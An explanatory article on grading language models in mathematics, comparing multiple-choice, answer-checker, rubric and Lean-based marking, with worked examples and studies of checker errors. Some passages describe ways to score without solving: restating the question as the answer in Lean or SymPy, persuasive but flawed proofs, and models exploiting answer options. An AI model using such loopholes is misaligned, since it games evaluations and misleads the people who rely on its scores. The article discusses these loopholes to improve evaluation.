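# Grading Language Models on Mathematics: Automatic Answer Checking and Expert Marking of Solutions

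## What a mathematics benchmark does and four ways to mark the same problem

A mathematics benchmark is a standard test of how well language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, solve mathematical problems. It consists of a fixed set of problems, a procedure for running models on them, a grader and a score. Because the set is fixed, every model gets the same problems. The procedure specifies the wording of the instructions, whether a model may run code, and how many attempts it gets, among other things. The grader, which may be a program, a person or another language model, marks each response. The score is usually the percentage of problems marked correct or, if the grader gives partial credit, the percentage of available points.

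A grader can mark a wrong answer or proof as right, which is a *false acceptance*, or mark a right one as wrong, which is a *false rejection*. If a grader rejects one model's correct answers because of their unusual format and accepts another model's fluent but wrong answers, the benchmark can rank the two models in the wrong order.

The grader's task depends on the problem. A *final-answer problem* ends in a single number, expression or option. The benchmark stores the correct answer, called the *reference answer*, and a program called an *answer checker* can extract the model's final answer and decide whether it matches. GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, three widely used benchmarks, use this method. A *proof problem* asks for a complete argument, so the grader must mark the argument itself, usually with a *rubric*, a written marking scheme that assigns points to steps. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation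 of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad: fix positive integers k and d, and prove that every digit of n^k in base 2n exceeds d once the odd number n is large enough. The question already states the conclusion, so there is no final answer for a program to check.

Some problems ask for both an answer and a proof of it, and the benchmark designer can choose how much of that to mark. Ma and colleagues' other example is one of these problems.

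### Problem 2 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students, who write full solutions to six problems over two days. Problem 2 of the 2024 contest asks for all pairs (a, b) of positive integers for which gcd(a^n + b, b^n + a) has the same value for every n from some point onward. The gcd, or greatest common divisor, of two numbers is the largest whole number that divides both. The only such pair is (1, 1).

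A few minutes of arithmetic point to that answer.

| Pair (a, b) | gcd for n = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| (1, 2) | 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1 |
| (1, 3) | 4, 2, 4, 2, 4, 2 |
| (2, 2) | 4, 6, 10, 18, 34, 66 |
| (2, 3) | 5, 1, 1, 1, 35, 1 |

The pair (1, 1) gives 2 for every n, while the values for every other pair in the table alternate, grow or change irregularly. A solver who sees this will answer (1, 1), which is correct. But the table proves very little. The pair (2, 3) gives 1 three times in a row and then 35, so a short run of equal values doesn't show that they will stay equal, and a pair whose values keep changing for the first million n might still become constant later. A proof must cover infinitely many pairs, and arbitrarily large n for each.

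The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Problems with Solutions* (2024) gives three proofs. The shortest uses the number K = ab + 1, which has no factor in common with a or b. It twice applies Euler's theorem, a standard result that gives an exponent φ(K) such that a and b, raised to any multiple of φ(K), both leave remainder 1 when divided by K.

1. Take a large n that is one less than a multiple of φ(K). Then a(a^n + b) = a^(n+1) + ab, which leaves the same remainder as 1 + ab. That is K itself, so the remainder is zero. Since K has no factor in common with a, K divides a^n + b. By the same reasoning K divides b^n + a, so K divides their gcd, which is g.

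2. Now take a large n that is exactly a multiple of φ(K). The gcd is still g, so K still divides a^n + b. But a^n + b now leaves the same remainder as 1 + b. So ab + 1 divides b + 1, which is possible only if a = 1. Swapping the roles of a and b gives b = 1.

In the table, the pair (2, 3) has K = 7 and φ(7) = 6, and the gcd is a multiple of 7 at n = 5 but 1 again at n = 6. Each step of the proof is short. The hard part is thinking of ab + 1, which doesn't appear in the question. A solver can guess the answer (1, 1) without that idea.

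### As a four-option question

The IMO does not set multiple-choice questions, but a designer could turn Problem 2 into one by offering these options:

- A: only (1, 1)
- B: all pairs with a = b
- C: all pairs with no common factor
- D: only (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1)

A program compares the model's letter with the stored letter, A, and the model's working does not affect the mark. A model that picks at random is right a quarter of the time. A model that can do small sums does much better by checking two rows of the table, because (2, 2) rules out B and (1, 2) rules out both C and D. The solver does not have to come up with an answer or consider any pair that the options leave out. Better wrong options would make elimination harder, but the right answer would still be among the options.

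Questions with only two possible answers are worse still, because a model can guess the answer without solving anything. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of olympiad-level benchmarks from Google DeepMind, one of which has 400 short-answer problems and excludes yes/no questions for this reason. One original problem asked whether a certain expression equals some fixed whole number for infinitely many triples of integers. The benchmark's version asks for the smallest whole number for which a closely related statement holds, and the answer is 3.

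### As a typed short answer

Without the options, the model has to produce (1, 1) itself. The answer checker looks for the final answer in the response and compares it with the reference answer. A response might end in "(1, 1)", in "a = b = 1" or in a sentence saying that both numbers must equal one. All three are correct, but a program that compares characters one by one would reject the last two. Luong and colleagues therefore use a language model as their answer checker. They prompt it to judge whether the two answers are mathematically equivalent and to ignore the steps that led to the final answer.

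This marking takes little work because it ignores the steps, but that is also its weakness. A response containing the five-row table and the words "so the answer is (1, 1)" earns the same mark as the official proof. A blind guess is less likely to be right than with four options, since the model could type anything, but (1, 1) is about the first pair anyone would try. Luong and colleagues remark that guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it, and their human graders list guessing from small cases among the common faults in models' solutions.

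A model can also get the mark by reproducing a memorized answer. The answer to Problem 2 has been public since 2024, so it may be in the model's training data, a problem known as *contamination*.

For some problems, the designer can make guessing harder by asking for a number computed from the full answer, such as how many solutions lie below 2,000. Luong and colleagues do this. This method barely helps with Problem 2 because, with only one solution, the sum of all values of a and b is 2, which is no harder to guess than the pair.

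### As a written proof marked from 0 to 7

Here the grader reads the whole solution and gives it a whole number of points up to seven, as at the IMO. The graders are people who know olympiad mathematics well, though researchers also try using language models as graders. Ma and colleagues adopted the seven-point scale partly because right-or-wrong marking gives a nearly complete proof the same mark as a worthless one.

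Their paper prints a rubric for a problem about polynomials. It awards one point for a preliminary reduction and two for each of three later steps, and it caps the total for a solution that stops early or has a flawed lemma. Working through particular examples earns nothing. An invented rubric for Problem 2, on the same pattern, might look like this:

| What the solution contains | Points |
|---|---|
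| A proof that ab + 1 divides both a^n + b and b^n + a for suitable large n | 4 |
| The deduction that ab + 1 divides g, and the second choice of n | 2 |
| The conclusion a = b = 1, with a check that (1, 1) works | 1 |
| Only the answer, or only a table of small cases | 0 |

The response that got full marks from the answer checker now gets 0. But a rubric built around one proof can be hard to apply to another. The second official solution takes the prime factors of ab + 1 one at a time and never uses Euler's theorem, so a marker who followed the table above exactly would have trouble scoring it. Ma and colleagues told their markers to treat the rubric as a reference for the expected path and to give credit for valid alternatives. This kind of marking takes judgment, and two competent people can differ by a point.

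A model can still score without solving the problem by writing something that looks like a proof. Art of Problem Solving's *2024 IMO Problems/Problem 2*, a wiki page for competition students, contains an example of such a proof. Its first solution correctly notes that (1, 1) works and then claims that g must equal either gcd(a, b) or twice that number. The claim is true, and the first official solution proves it, but the wiki's proof is wrong. It subtracts a − b from a^N + b and gets a^N + a, when the result is a^N − a + 2b. It then argues that a^N + a and a have no common factor, although a divides both. A tired marker who knows the claim is true could easily miss these errors, which would lead to a false acceptance of the proof. An answer checker would not examine the proof at all.

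Recall is a danger here too, since a model can reproduce a published proof it has seen. Luong and colleagues therefore disguised Problem 2 before putting it in their proof-writing benchmark. They renamed a and b as x and y and replaced the second number in the gcd with

(y − x)(S − 1), where S = x^(n−1) + x^(n−2)y + … + y^(n−1).

Since (y − x)S is y^n − x^n, this number equals (y^n + x) − (x^n + y), and subtracting one number from the other doesn't change their gcd. The new question is when the sequence of gcds has a limit, which for whole numbers means being eventually constant. So the problem and its answer are the same, but a model that relies on matching the original wording will not find a match. A model that tries small cases will still arrive at (1, 1), but that is not enough if the marker requires a proof.

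### As a theorem in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, in which a small trusted program, the *kernel*, checks every step. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, put Problem 2 into Lean, and his version, *Imo2024P2*, appears in Compfiles, a public catalog of competition problems. The solver must fill in the set of pairs that make up the answer and a proof that a pair (a, b) belongs to that set exactly when suitable g and N exist. The finished solution follows the ab + 1 argument. Compfiles imported it from *IMO 2024 Q2* in mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

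The kernel checks only the formal text, so the marking of the proof is automatic and very strict. Style doesn't affect the result, and a proof with a step like the wiki's bad subtraction would fail. But the kernel doesn't check whether the answer is a real one. A solver could fill the first blank with "the set of all pairs for which suitable g and N exist". The theorem would then be that the condition holds exactly when the condition holds, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof. Myers warns about this in *IMO Lean formalization conventions* and concludes that a person must decide whether the answer is real.

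Many Lean benchmarks avoid the issue by including the answer in the statement, so the model only has to supply the proof. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls this format "Easy Mode". It gives away little in Problem 2, where the answer is not the hard part, but in other problems finding the answer is most of the work.

Someone also has to translate the problem correctly, and mistakes are easy to make. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so if the translator forgets to say that a and b are positive, every pair (0, b) with b positive satisfies the condition, since the gcd of b and b^n is b for every n of at least 1. The answer (1, 1) is then false, and the kernel will reject every attempt to prove it, however well the model has understood the original IMO problem. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, treats the validity of a proof and the meaning of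 the theorem as separate questions, and the kernel settles only the validity. It also advises extra precautions against proofs that exploit the software, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. In July 2026 the developers fixed a kernel bug that a hostile program could have used to get a false theorem accepted, according to the release note for *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* in the Lean Language Reference. The bug did not affect the recommended checking tool.

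A correct proof in English earns no marks in this format until the model has also written it in Lean, so the mark depends on skill in a particular programming language as well as in mathematics.

### Four aims in conflict

A benchmark designer wants marking that is cheap and correct, problems that cover a wide range of mathematics, and a test that is quick to repeat for each new model. No way of marking Problem 2 achieves all of these goals.

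Marking methods that are cheap also tend to be quick to repeat. A reference answer is written once and can then be used to mark every later model, whereas an expert's marks apply only to the proofs that the expert has read, and the next model will write new ones. This is a large part of the appeal of automatic marking. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends it particularly to organizations that are short of time, expertise or resources.

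Correctness and coverage are harder to combine with the other two. An answer checker can judge answers almost perfectly and still tell us little about reasoning, and it can't mark problems that have no short answer. At olympiad level, this limit affects geometry most. Luong and colleagues observe that most olympiad geometry problems ask for proofs, which makes it difficult to build a short-answer test from them. Lean can check proofs, but only of statements that somebody has translated correctly into its formal language. Human experts can mark almost any solution in ordinary mathematical language, and Ma and colleagues describe expert marking as accurate, slow and costly.

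## Why GSM8K, MATH and MMLU were built on answers a program can check

MMLU, MATH and GSM8K appeared between September 2020 and October 2021, when even the largest language models failed most school mathematics problems. Expert marking would have added little, because the solutions models wrote were mostly illogical. Researchers wanted to know whether a model could get answers right at all, on enough problems to rule out luck, and a program can check this. MMLU asks for a letter, MATH for an expression in a box, and GSM8K for a number at the end of a worked solution.

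### MMLU: a letter

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a general exam of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from law to astronomy. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. Only a few hundred of the questions are about mathematics, and they range from elementary word problems to abstract algebra.

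One of the high school questions asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. The reference answer is B, which is 76.

MMLU's original scoring method doesn't require the model to write anything. The prompt names the subject, gives up to five solved examples and the new question, and ends with "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The scoring program takes whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's choice and compares it with the stored answer.

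Some researchers were arguing at the time for testing models on the text they generate. Hendrycks and colleagues replied that generated text is "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and has no standard metric, so they used multiple choice for MMLU. Their main aim was breadth, and marking free answers in 57 subjects would be very hard because it would take lawyers, doctors, historians and physicists as well as mathematicians.

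### MATH: a boxed expression

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high school competitions, with 5,000 set aside for testing. The problems cover seven subjects at five levels of difficulty. Each has a worked solution with the final answer inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a box around it.

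In one MATH problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must count the different groups of two he can choose. Two yellows make one group and two different colors make six, so the final answer, written in a box, is 7. The program finds the box in the model's output and compares its contents with the reference answer. The reference answers follow fixed formatting rules, such as simplifying every probability to lowest terms, so that a right answer will usually match.

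"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" gives two reasons for using answers a program can check. They can be scored by exact match instead of "heuristic metrics such as BLEU", which compare wording. They also avoid the need for formal proof languages, which much of the earlier work on machine reasoning had used. Translating advanced mathematics into such a language by hand takes a very long time, and the team wanted to test models on mathematics as people write it.

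In the first tests, the best model scored 6.9%, while six university students, each given 20 of the problems and an hour, scored between 40% and 90%. The team estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to reach 40% by increasing its size alone.

### GSM8K: a number

GSM8K is named for "grade school math" and its size, about 8,500 problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, paid people to write the problems from scratch and reserved 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Mrs. Lim gets 68 gallons of milk one morning, 82 that evening, and 18 fewer the next morning than the first. She sells all but 24 gallons at $3.50 each. She therefore gets 200 gallons in total and sells 176 of them for $616. The stored solution explains these steps in ordinary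 English and ends with a marker and the number 616. The program that scores a model checks only the final number.

Cobbe and colleagues argue for choices such as varied wording and solutions in plain language, but say little in defense of the answer check. The format also helped them check the benchmark itself, since they could compare the answers that different workers gave to the same problem. From the disagreements, they estimated that under 2% of the problems contain serious errors. One of the three examples they print seems to have such an error. Tina has 36 sodas and her guests drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22, which leaves 14, but the stored solution adds an extra 3 and ends with 11, so a model that answers 14 gets no credit.

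### The alternatives: comparing wording and reading solutions

BLEU, a machine translation score that the MATH team rejected, measures how many of the one-, two-, three- and four-word runs in a text also occur in a reference text. Suppose the reference is "She sold 176 gallons, so her revenue was 616 dollars." A model that writes the same sentence with 661 in place of 616 gets nine of the ten single words right, seven of nine pairs, six of eight triples and five of seven runs of four. BLEU multiplies these fractions and takes the fourth root, which gives about 0.78 out of 1. A model that writes "Mrs. Lim made $616" gets 0, because it shares no pair of words with the reference. A one-word error that may be minor in a translation can make a mathematical answer wrong.

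Human readers would get both of these right, but they would have too much to read. At five minutes a solution, one person would need about ten working weeks to mark one set of solutions to MATH's 5,000 test problems. The MATH team reported results for seven model setups, which would take that person more than a year to mark.

Small tests give noisy scores. If a model's true success rate is 50%, its score on 5,000 problems will usually fall within about 1.4 percentage points of that. On 100 problems, which a person could mark in a day, the margin is about 10 points, so a weaker model can easily outscore a better one by chance.

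An answer checker also gives the same response the same mark every time. A university group and a company can therefore test different models and compare the results without agreeing on a rubric or training markers, as long as they use the same program and prompts. With MMLU, groups often used different programs or prompts.

### Three ways to score the same multiple-choice test

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the AI company Hugging Face, noticed that its MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA models were far below the published ones. The company's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to differences between programs that were all supposed to run MMLU.

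The original program picks the most probable of the four letters, even if the model gives some other word a higher probability. HELM, an evaluation suite from Stanford, uses the token the model generates, so an unrelated word counts as wrong. The leaderboard used a program from the nonprofit EleutherAI that compared the probabilities of the four complete options, including both the letter and the text after it. The table shows the percentage scores for five of the eight models that Hugging Face tested.

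| Model | Most probable letter (original) | Generated letter (HELM) | Most probable full option (EleutherAI, January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Switching between letter probabilities and generated letters changed no model's score by more than 2.4 points. Scoring the full options lowered LLaMA-65B's score by about 15 points and put it behind Falcon-40B, which it beat under the other two methods. The two weakest models in the table, which scored close to chance on letters, gained 7 points or more when the full options were scored. The prompts also differed slightly, so the scoring rule may not explain all of these changes. EleutherAI later changed its program to match the original.

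The problem continued after these older models. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) notes that nearly every language model's evaluation included an MMLU score, but some developers had used non-standard prompting, which made the scores hard to compare.

All three methods also prevent the model from working through a problem before it answers, which is a serious handicap in mathematics. On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out a solution first and 5.2% when it had to answer at once. But on MATH, writing out solutions first lowered the accuracy of a smaller model, GPT-2, from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because early mistakes led to later ones. Today's reasoning models always write out their thinking before they answer, so testers have to read the answer from generated text.

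### Options make a question easier

MMLU's questions have four options, so a model that can solve a share k of them and guesses the rest will score s = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (4s − 1)/3. In 2020, the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% on MMLU, so by this formula it could solve about 25% of the questions. It scored 29.9% on elementary mathematics, where the formula gives about 7%. GSM8K and MATH don't need this correction because a blind guess at a typed answer is rarely right.

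The formula assumes that a model either solves a question or picks at random, but a model can also eliminate options, as in the four-option version of the IMO problem. In the question about the list from 25 to 100, 22 and 23 are far too small, and the solver can see the trap from the remaining choice between 75 and 76. A solver can also work backward from the options. Another MMLU question gives exchange rates between the invented units daps, yaps and baps and asks how many daps equal 42 baps. A solver can convert the options to baps one at a time until one gives 42.

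Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured the effect of answer options by giving 27 models the same questions with and without them. The questions came from 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and MATH. For GSM8K and MATH, they used existing multiple-choice versions whose wrong options came from the mistakes of 60 open models. Models above about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning.

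Guessing explains only part of that gap. By the formula above, a model that scores 60% without options should score 70% with them, but nearly every model did better than its prediction. Of the questions that a reasoning model got right only with options, it solved about 23% by working out an answer and choosing the nearest option. Some of the information was in the options themselves, since Qwen3 32B scored 13 points above chance when it saw the options without the question. Adding more options doesn't reliably prevent this. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has ten per question, and reasoning models still got more out of its options alone than other models got out of MMLU's four.

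The 30 to 40 point gap is probably an overestimate for mathematics. The figure pools mathematics with other subjects, and the answer options helped models most on tests originally written as multiple choice, such as a set of common-sense questions about everyday physics. Rule-based grading of the free-text answers may also have widened the gap by rejecting some correct ones.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), a more recent study outside mathematics, found a smaller gap. Six chatbots answered 150 questions about the news and got 86.9% right with five options to choose from and 70–71% without. But the same models did best in both formats, which suggests that multiple choice can still rank models while overstating what they can do. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that choosing from a list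 tests whether a model can recognize a good answer, while most users need it to produce one.

Models can answer multiple-choice questions faster. *EQUATOR* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which a 32-billion-parameter model took 7 hours to write out its answers to GSM8K and 13 minutes to answer a four-option version. Choosing a letter takes one prediction per question, while writing a solution takes hundreds. The speed mattered a great deal to researchers with a few graphics cards, though it matters less now that models need to reason at length to do well.

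### Answer checks as a training signal

A program that marks answers can also produce training data, and GSM8K came with a demonstration. Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model, called a verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Their method had four steps:

1. Train a generator, the model that writes solutions, on the GSM8K training problems.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems.
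3. Label each solution as correct if its final answer matches the reference answer, and as incorrect otherwise.
4. Train the verifier on these labels.

On a test problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the verifier picks the one with the highest estimated probability of being correct. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times bigger. Step 3 was feasible only because a program could label its 750,000 solutions.

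The labels were imperfect, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge, because a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning counted as correct. A small verifier worked well with a large generator, which they think suggests that the verifier may often rely on rough cues instead of checking the steps. Performance improved as the generator wrote more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then fell. They suggest that this is because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

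Later developers used the check to train the solver directly, by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program rewards each attempt whose final answer matches, and training makes attempts like those more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, partly in this way. Reasoning models scored much higher on final-answer problems than earlier models. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a high school contest. Models released before September 2024 scored below 10%, and scores rose sharply with OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning models that followed. The timing is consistent with this training having helped, but a plot of scores by release date can't separate its effect from everything else that changed.

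Training of this kind gave developers a strong reason to collect problems with checkable answers, and the same problems can serve as tests. For example, the team at MathArena, the project that ran the HMMT test, builds benchmark questions from recent mathematics papers with a mostly automatic process. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes running that process on older papers to produce almost 6,000 checkable questions for training.

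The answer format also seems to have shaped how models write. When Balunovic and colleagues had people mark models' proofs in 2025, they found that some models put a box around an entire proof or assumed that every response must be a number. These habits were less common by that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad than in an evaluation a few months earlier.

### AIME: a whole number from 0 to 999

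As scores on MATH rose, many researchers turned to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one of the contests that MATH had drawn on. AIME is a qualifying round for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, with two papers of 15 problems each year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, and the checker doesn't have to handle fractions, units or algebraic expressions. *USA* (2026), a paper about a training method for language agents, attributes the unambiguity of automatic exact-match marking to this integer format.

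Contest setters can fit quite varied problems into this format. The first problem of the 2025 AIME I is to find the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9(b + 7) − (9b + 7) = 56, b + 7 must divide 56, so b is 21 or 49 and the answer is 70. Asking for the sum turns a list of bases into one number, but a solver who finds only one of the two bases gets no credit.

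AIME has new problems every year, which helps against contamination. But it has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth more than 3 percentage points of the score. Balunovic and colleagues have each model answer every problem four times and average the results, which reduces the noise between attempts but doesn't add problems. The test is cheap to run. They spent about $2,000 on queries to test more than 50 models on all their competitions, and one GPT-5 run through a final-answer contest cost $4.83 on average. GPT-5 scored 95% on AIME 2025, against 84.4% for the top 1% of human participants.

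### Where these tests stand in 2026

All four tests have reached *saturation*, meaning the best models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. MMLU's creators estimated that experts would score about 90%, and by 2024 a version of GPT-4 had reached 88.7%. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* cites saturation, including on MMLU, as a reason for changing the tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 2025, Balunovic and colleagues described GSM8K and MATH as largely saturated and expected final-answer competitions to become saturated too, possibly as early as 2026.

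Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT, and they no longer use either test to rank current models. MATH places AIME problems at its highest level of difficulty, so a MATH score adds little information about a model that solves nearly all of a new AIME paper, and a GSM8K score adds even less. The remaining errors are also a poorer measure of the model's ability, since some of them come from faulty reference answers like the one for Tina's sodas.

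Harder final-answer tests made from competition problems have not stayed difficult for long either. MathArena's Apex set consists of 12 problems from 2025 contests that four leading models failed on every attempt in August of that year. In 2026 the best score was 80%.

The older tests remain useful for small models and for testing whether a new training method helps, as *USA* does with AIME 2025. For the strongest models, Dekoninck and colleagues now use ArXivMath, a set of final-answer questions that they draw from new research papers each month. In August 2026 they made it harder by favoring questions that had been open until the paper appeared. The top model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 96.5% on that month's edition and 90.4% on October's.

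## How a program decides that an answer matches

An answer checker finds the final answer in the model's response, cleans up the text and compares the result with the reference answer. It usually compares the characters first. If they differ, it may then use algebra software, a numerical test or a language model, because equal answers can be written in very different ways. In an example from Luong and colleagues, the reference answer is (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞), meaning all numbers below −4 and all numbers above it, and the model replies "all real numbers except −4". The reply is correct, but a program that can read only mathematical notation will mark it wrong.

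### Finding the final answer

A response may run to thousands of words, and the checker has to find the one expression that answers the question. Some checkers have required models to give the answer in a fixed sentence. The Open LLM Leaderboard used to include MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 of the hardest MATH problems. Models had to write "Final answer is", then the answer, then "I hope it is correct." A response that ended "So it's 1/9" got no credit. Neither did a response that put its answer in a box, although MATH's own solutions do that.

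Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that when the company replaced this checker with Math-Verify and marked all 3,751 models again, scores rose by an average of 4.66 percentage points, or 61 problems. Scores for the Qwen models more than doubled. Those for the DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually box their answers and the old checker couldn't read boxes. Some models climbed 200 places or more on the overall leaderboard without solving any new problems.

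Math-Verify looks for the answer with a list of search patterns. According to its documentation, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, it tries the most specific answer formats first and the most general last. If a pattern matches in several places, the program starts with the last match, and it keeps the first match that it can turn into a mathematical expression. Starting with the last match is sensible because the answer usually comes after the working, but a general pattern can still pick the wrong number. A response to the GSM8K problem about Mrs. Lim's milk might end "She makes $616 by selling 176 gallons." A checker that falls back on the last number in the text would read the answer as 176 instead of 616.

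Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors by automatic graders. They cite one case in which the extraction method alone changed scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

### Cleaning the text and comparing characters

MATH stores its reference answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which \frac{1}{2} prints a fraction. A model may write \dfrac{1}{2}, which prints the same fraction larger, or add a period after the answer. The cleaning step removes such differences, for example by deleting spaces and size commands, so that the checker can compare the two answers character by character.

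Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four checkers on rewritten versions of 4,990 reference answers, about 3,000 of which came from existing datasets such as GSM8K and MATH. The rewriting can't change an answer's value, so every rejection is an error, and nobody has to judge which answers are right.

| Checker | Rewritten answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Text cleaner from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% |
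| Three-step checker: exact text, then decimals, then algebra software | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default settings for LaTeX | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions only | 53.8% |

The simplest program scores highest partly because Xin tested each checker only on the kinds of rewriting it is meant to handle. The text cleaner rejected every unreduced fraction and every rewritten set, but these rejections did not lower its score. With Math-Verify's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. For example, it accepted \frac{1}{2} but rejected the same text with a period or a line break at the end.

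Real models do not produce all these variations equally often, so the percentages do not measure points lost on a benchmark. However, the name of a checker is not enough to interpret a score, since the two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), about the training of an open reasoning model, warns that Math-Verify can also damage a reference answer that it reads directly. The Skywork team therefore put each reference answer in a box first.

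An exact match is nearly always right, but requiring one rejects many correct answers. A checker that only compares characters will reject 1000 for 10^3, 0.5 for 1/2, and a correct list of solutions in a different order. Cleaning the answers before comparing them can cause the opposite error if it removes too much. A program that deletes units will accept "3 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours".

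### Comparing expressions with algebra software

Many checkers next use SymPy, a free Python library for algebra. The checker converts both answers from text into SymPy expressions, subtracts one from the other and simplifies the difference. If the result is 0, the answers are equal. For example, if the reference answer is 2^(−2/3) and the model writes 1/∛4, the strings don't match, but the difference simplifies to 0 because ∛4 is 2^(2/3).

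The conversion fails easily. Hugging Face lists answers that the leaderboard's old checker could not convert, including 100%, a matrix and a union of two intervals. The old checker also cut the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 down to 0. In Xin's tests, the three-step checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten answers, including every unreduced fraction and every set. Its verdicts on the rest were all correct. A benchmark would normally mark an answer wrong if the checker failed to process it.

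SymPy can represent (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞) as a union of intervals, but someone has to write rules that turn phrases such as "all real numbers except −4" and "every real x other than −4" into the same object. FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, avoids this difficulty by including only problems whose answers are numbers or objects that SymPy can represent. Luong and colleagues object that this limits the problems a benchmark can include.

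Even after a successful conversion, the program may lack the context to compare two answers correctly. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.5π and 90°, which are the same angle but look like different numbers if the program ignores the units. Automatic checking also has a mathematical limit, since Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can always decide whether a formula built from a variable with ordinary operations, sines, exponentials and absolute values equals zero for every value of the variable. Practical checkers therefore need a time limit, which was five seconds per comparison in Xin's tests.

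Symbolic comparison can also accept answers it shouldn't. If a question asks for 37 × 43, a response that just repeats "37 × 43" will match the reference answer, 1,591, because SymPy does the multiplication for the model. Myers warns about a similar loophole in Lean, where a solver can restate the question as its answer.

### Comparing decimals

A checker can also convert both answers to decimals and accept the model's answer if the two are close enough. This method accepts 0.333333 for 1/3, which the leaderboard's old checker rejected. For expressions with variables, the checker can substitute numbers and compare the results. It should try several values, since different expressions sometimes agree at some values, as 2x and x² do at x = 0 and x = 2.

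The hard part is choosing the tolerance. The three-step checker accepts an answer a for a reference answer r if

|a − r| / |r| ≤ 0.0001.

If the model's answer is off by one, its relative error is 1/r, where r is the reference answer, so the checker accepts it whenever r is at least 10,000. In Xin's tests, the checker rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was above 10,000. It also accepted 10,001 when the reference answer was 10,000. This error can't affect AIME, whose answers are at most 999, but it can affect counting problems with large answers, and being off by one is a common mistake in counting.

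The same tolerance can be too strict when the reference answer is rounded. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of right answers that checkers reject, includes a problem about two workers who would take 12 and 14 days to do a job alone. Together they take 84/13 days, or about 6.4615. The reference answer is 6.46, which is off by about 0.024%, so a checker with a tolerance of 0.01% would reject the exact answer.

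### How often rule-based checkers reject right answers

To look for false rejections, Xu and colleagues had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, try each of more than 250,000 problems four times. They marked the answers with Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker that developers often use in training, and collected about 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but failed the check. Two language models then reviewed these responses, and both judged about 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, to be correct. The team read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with the models on one.

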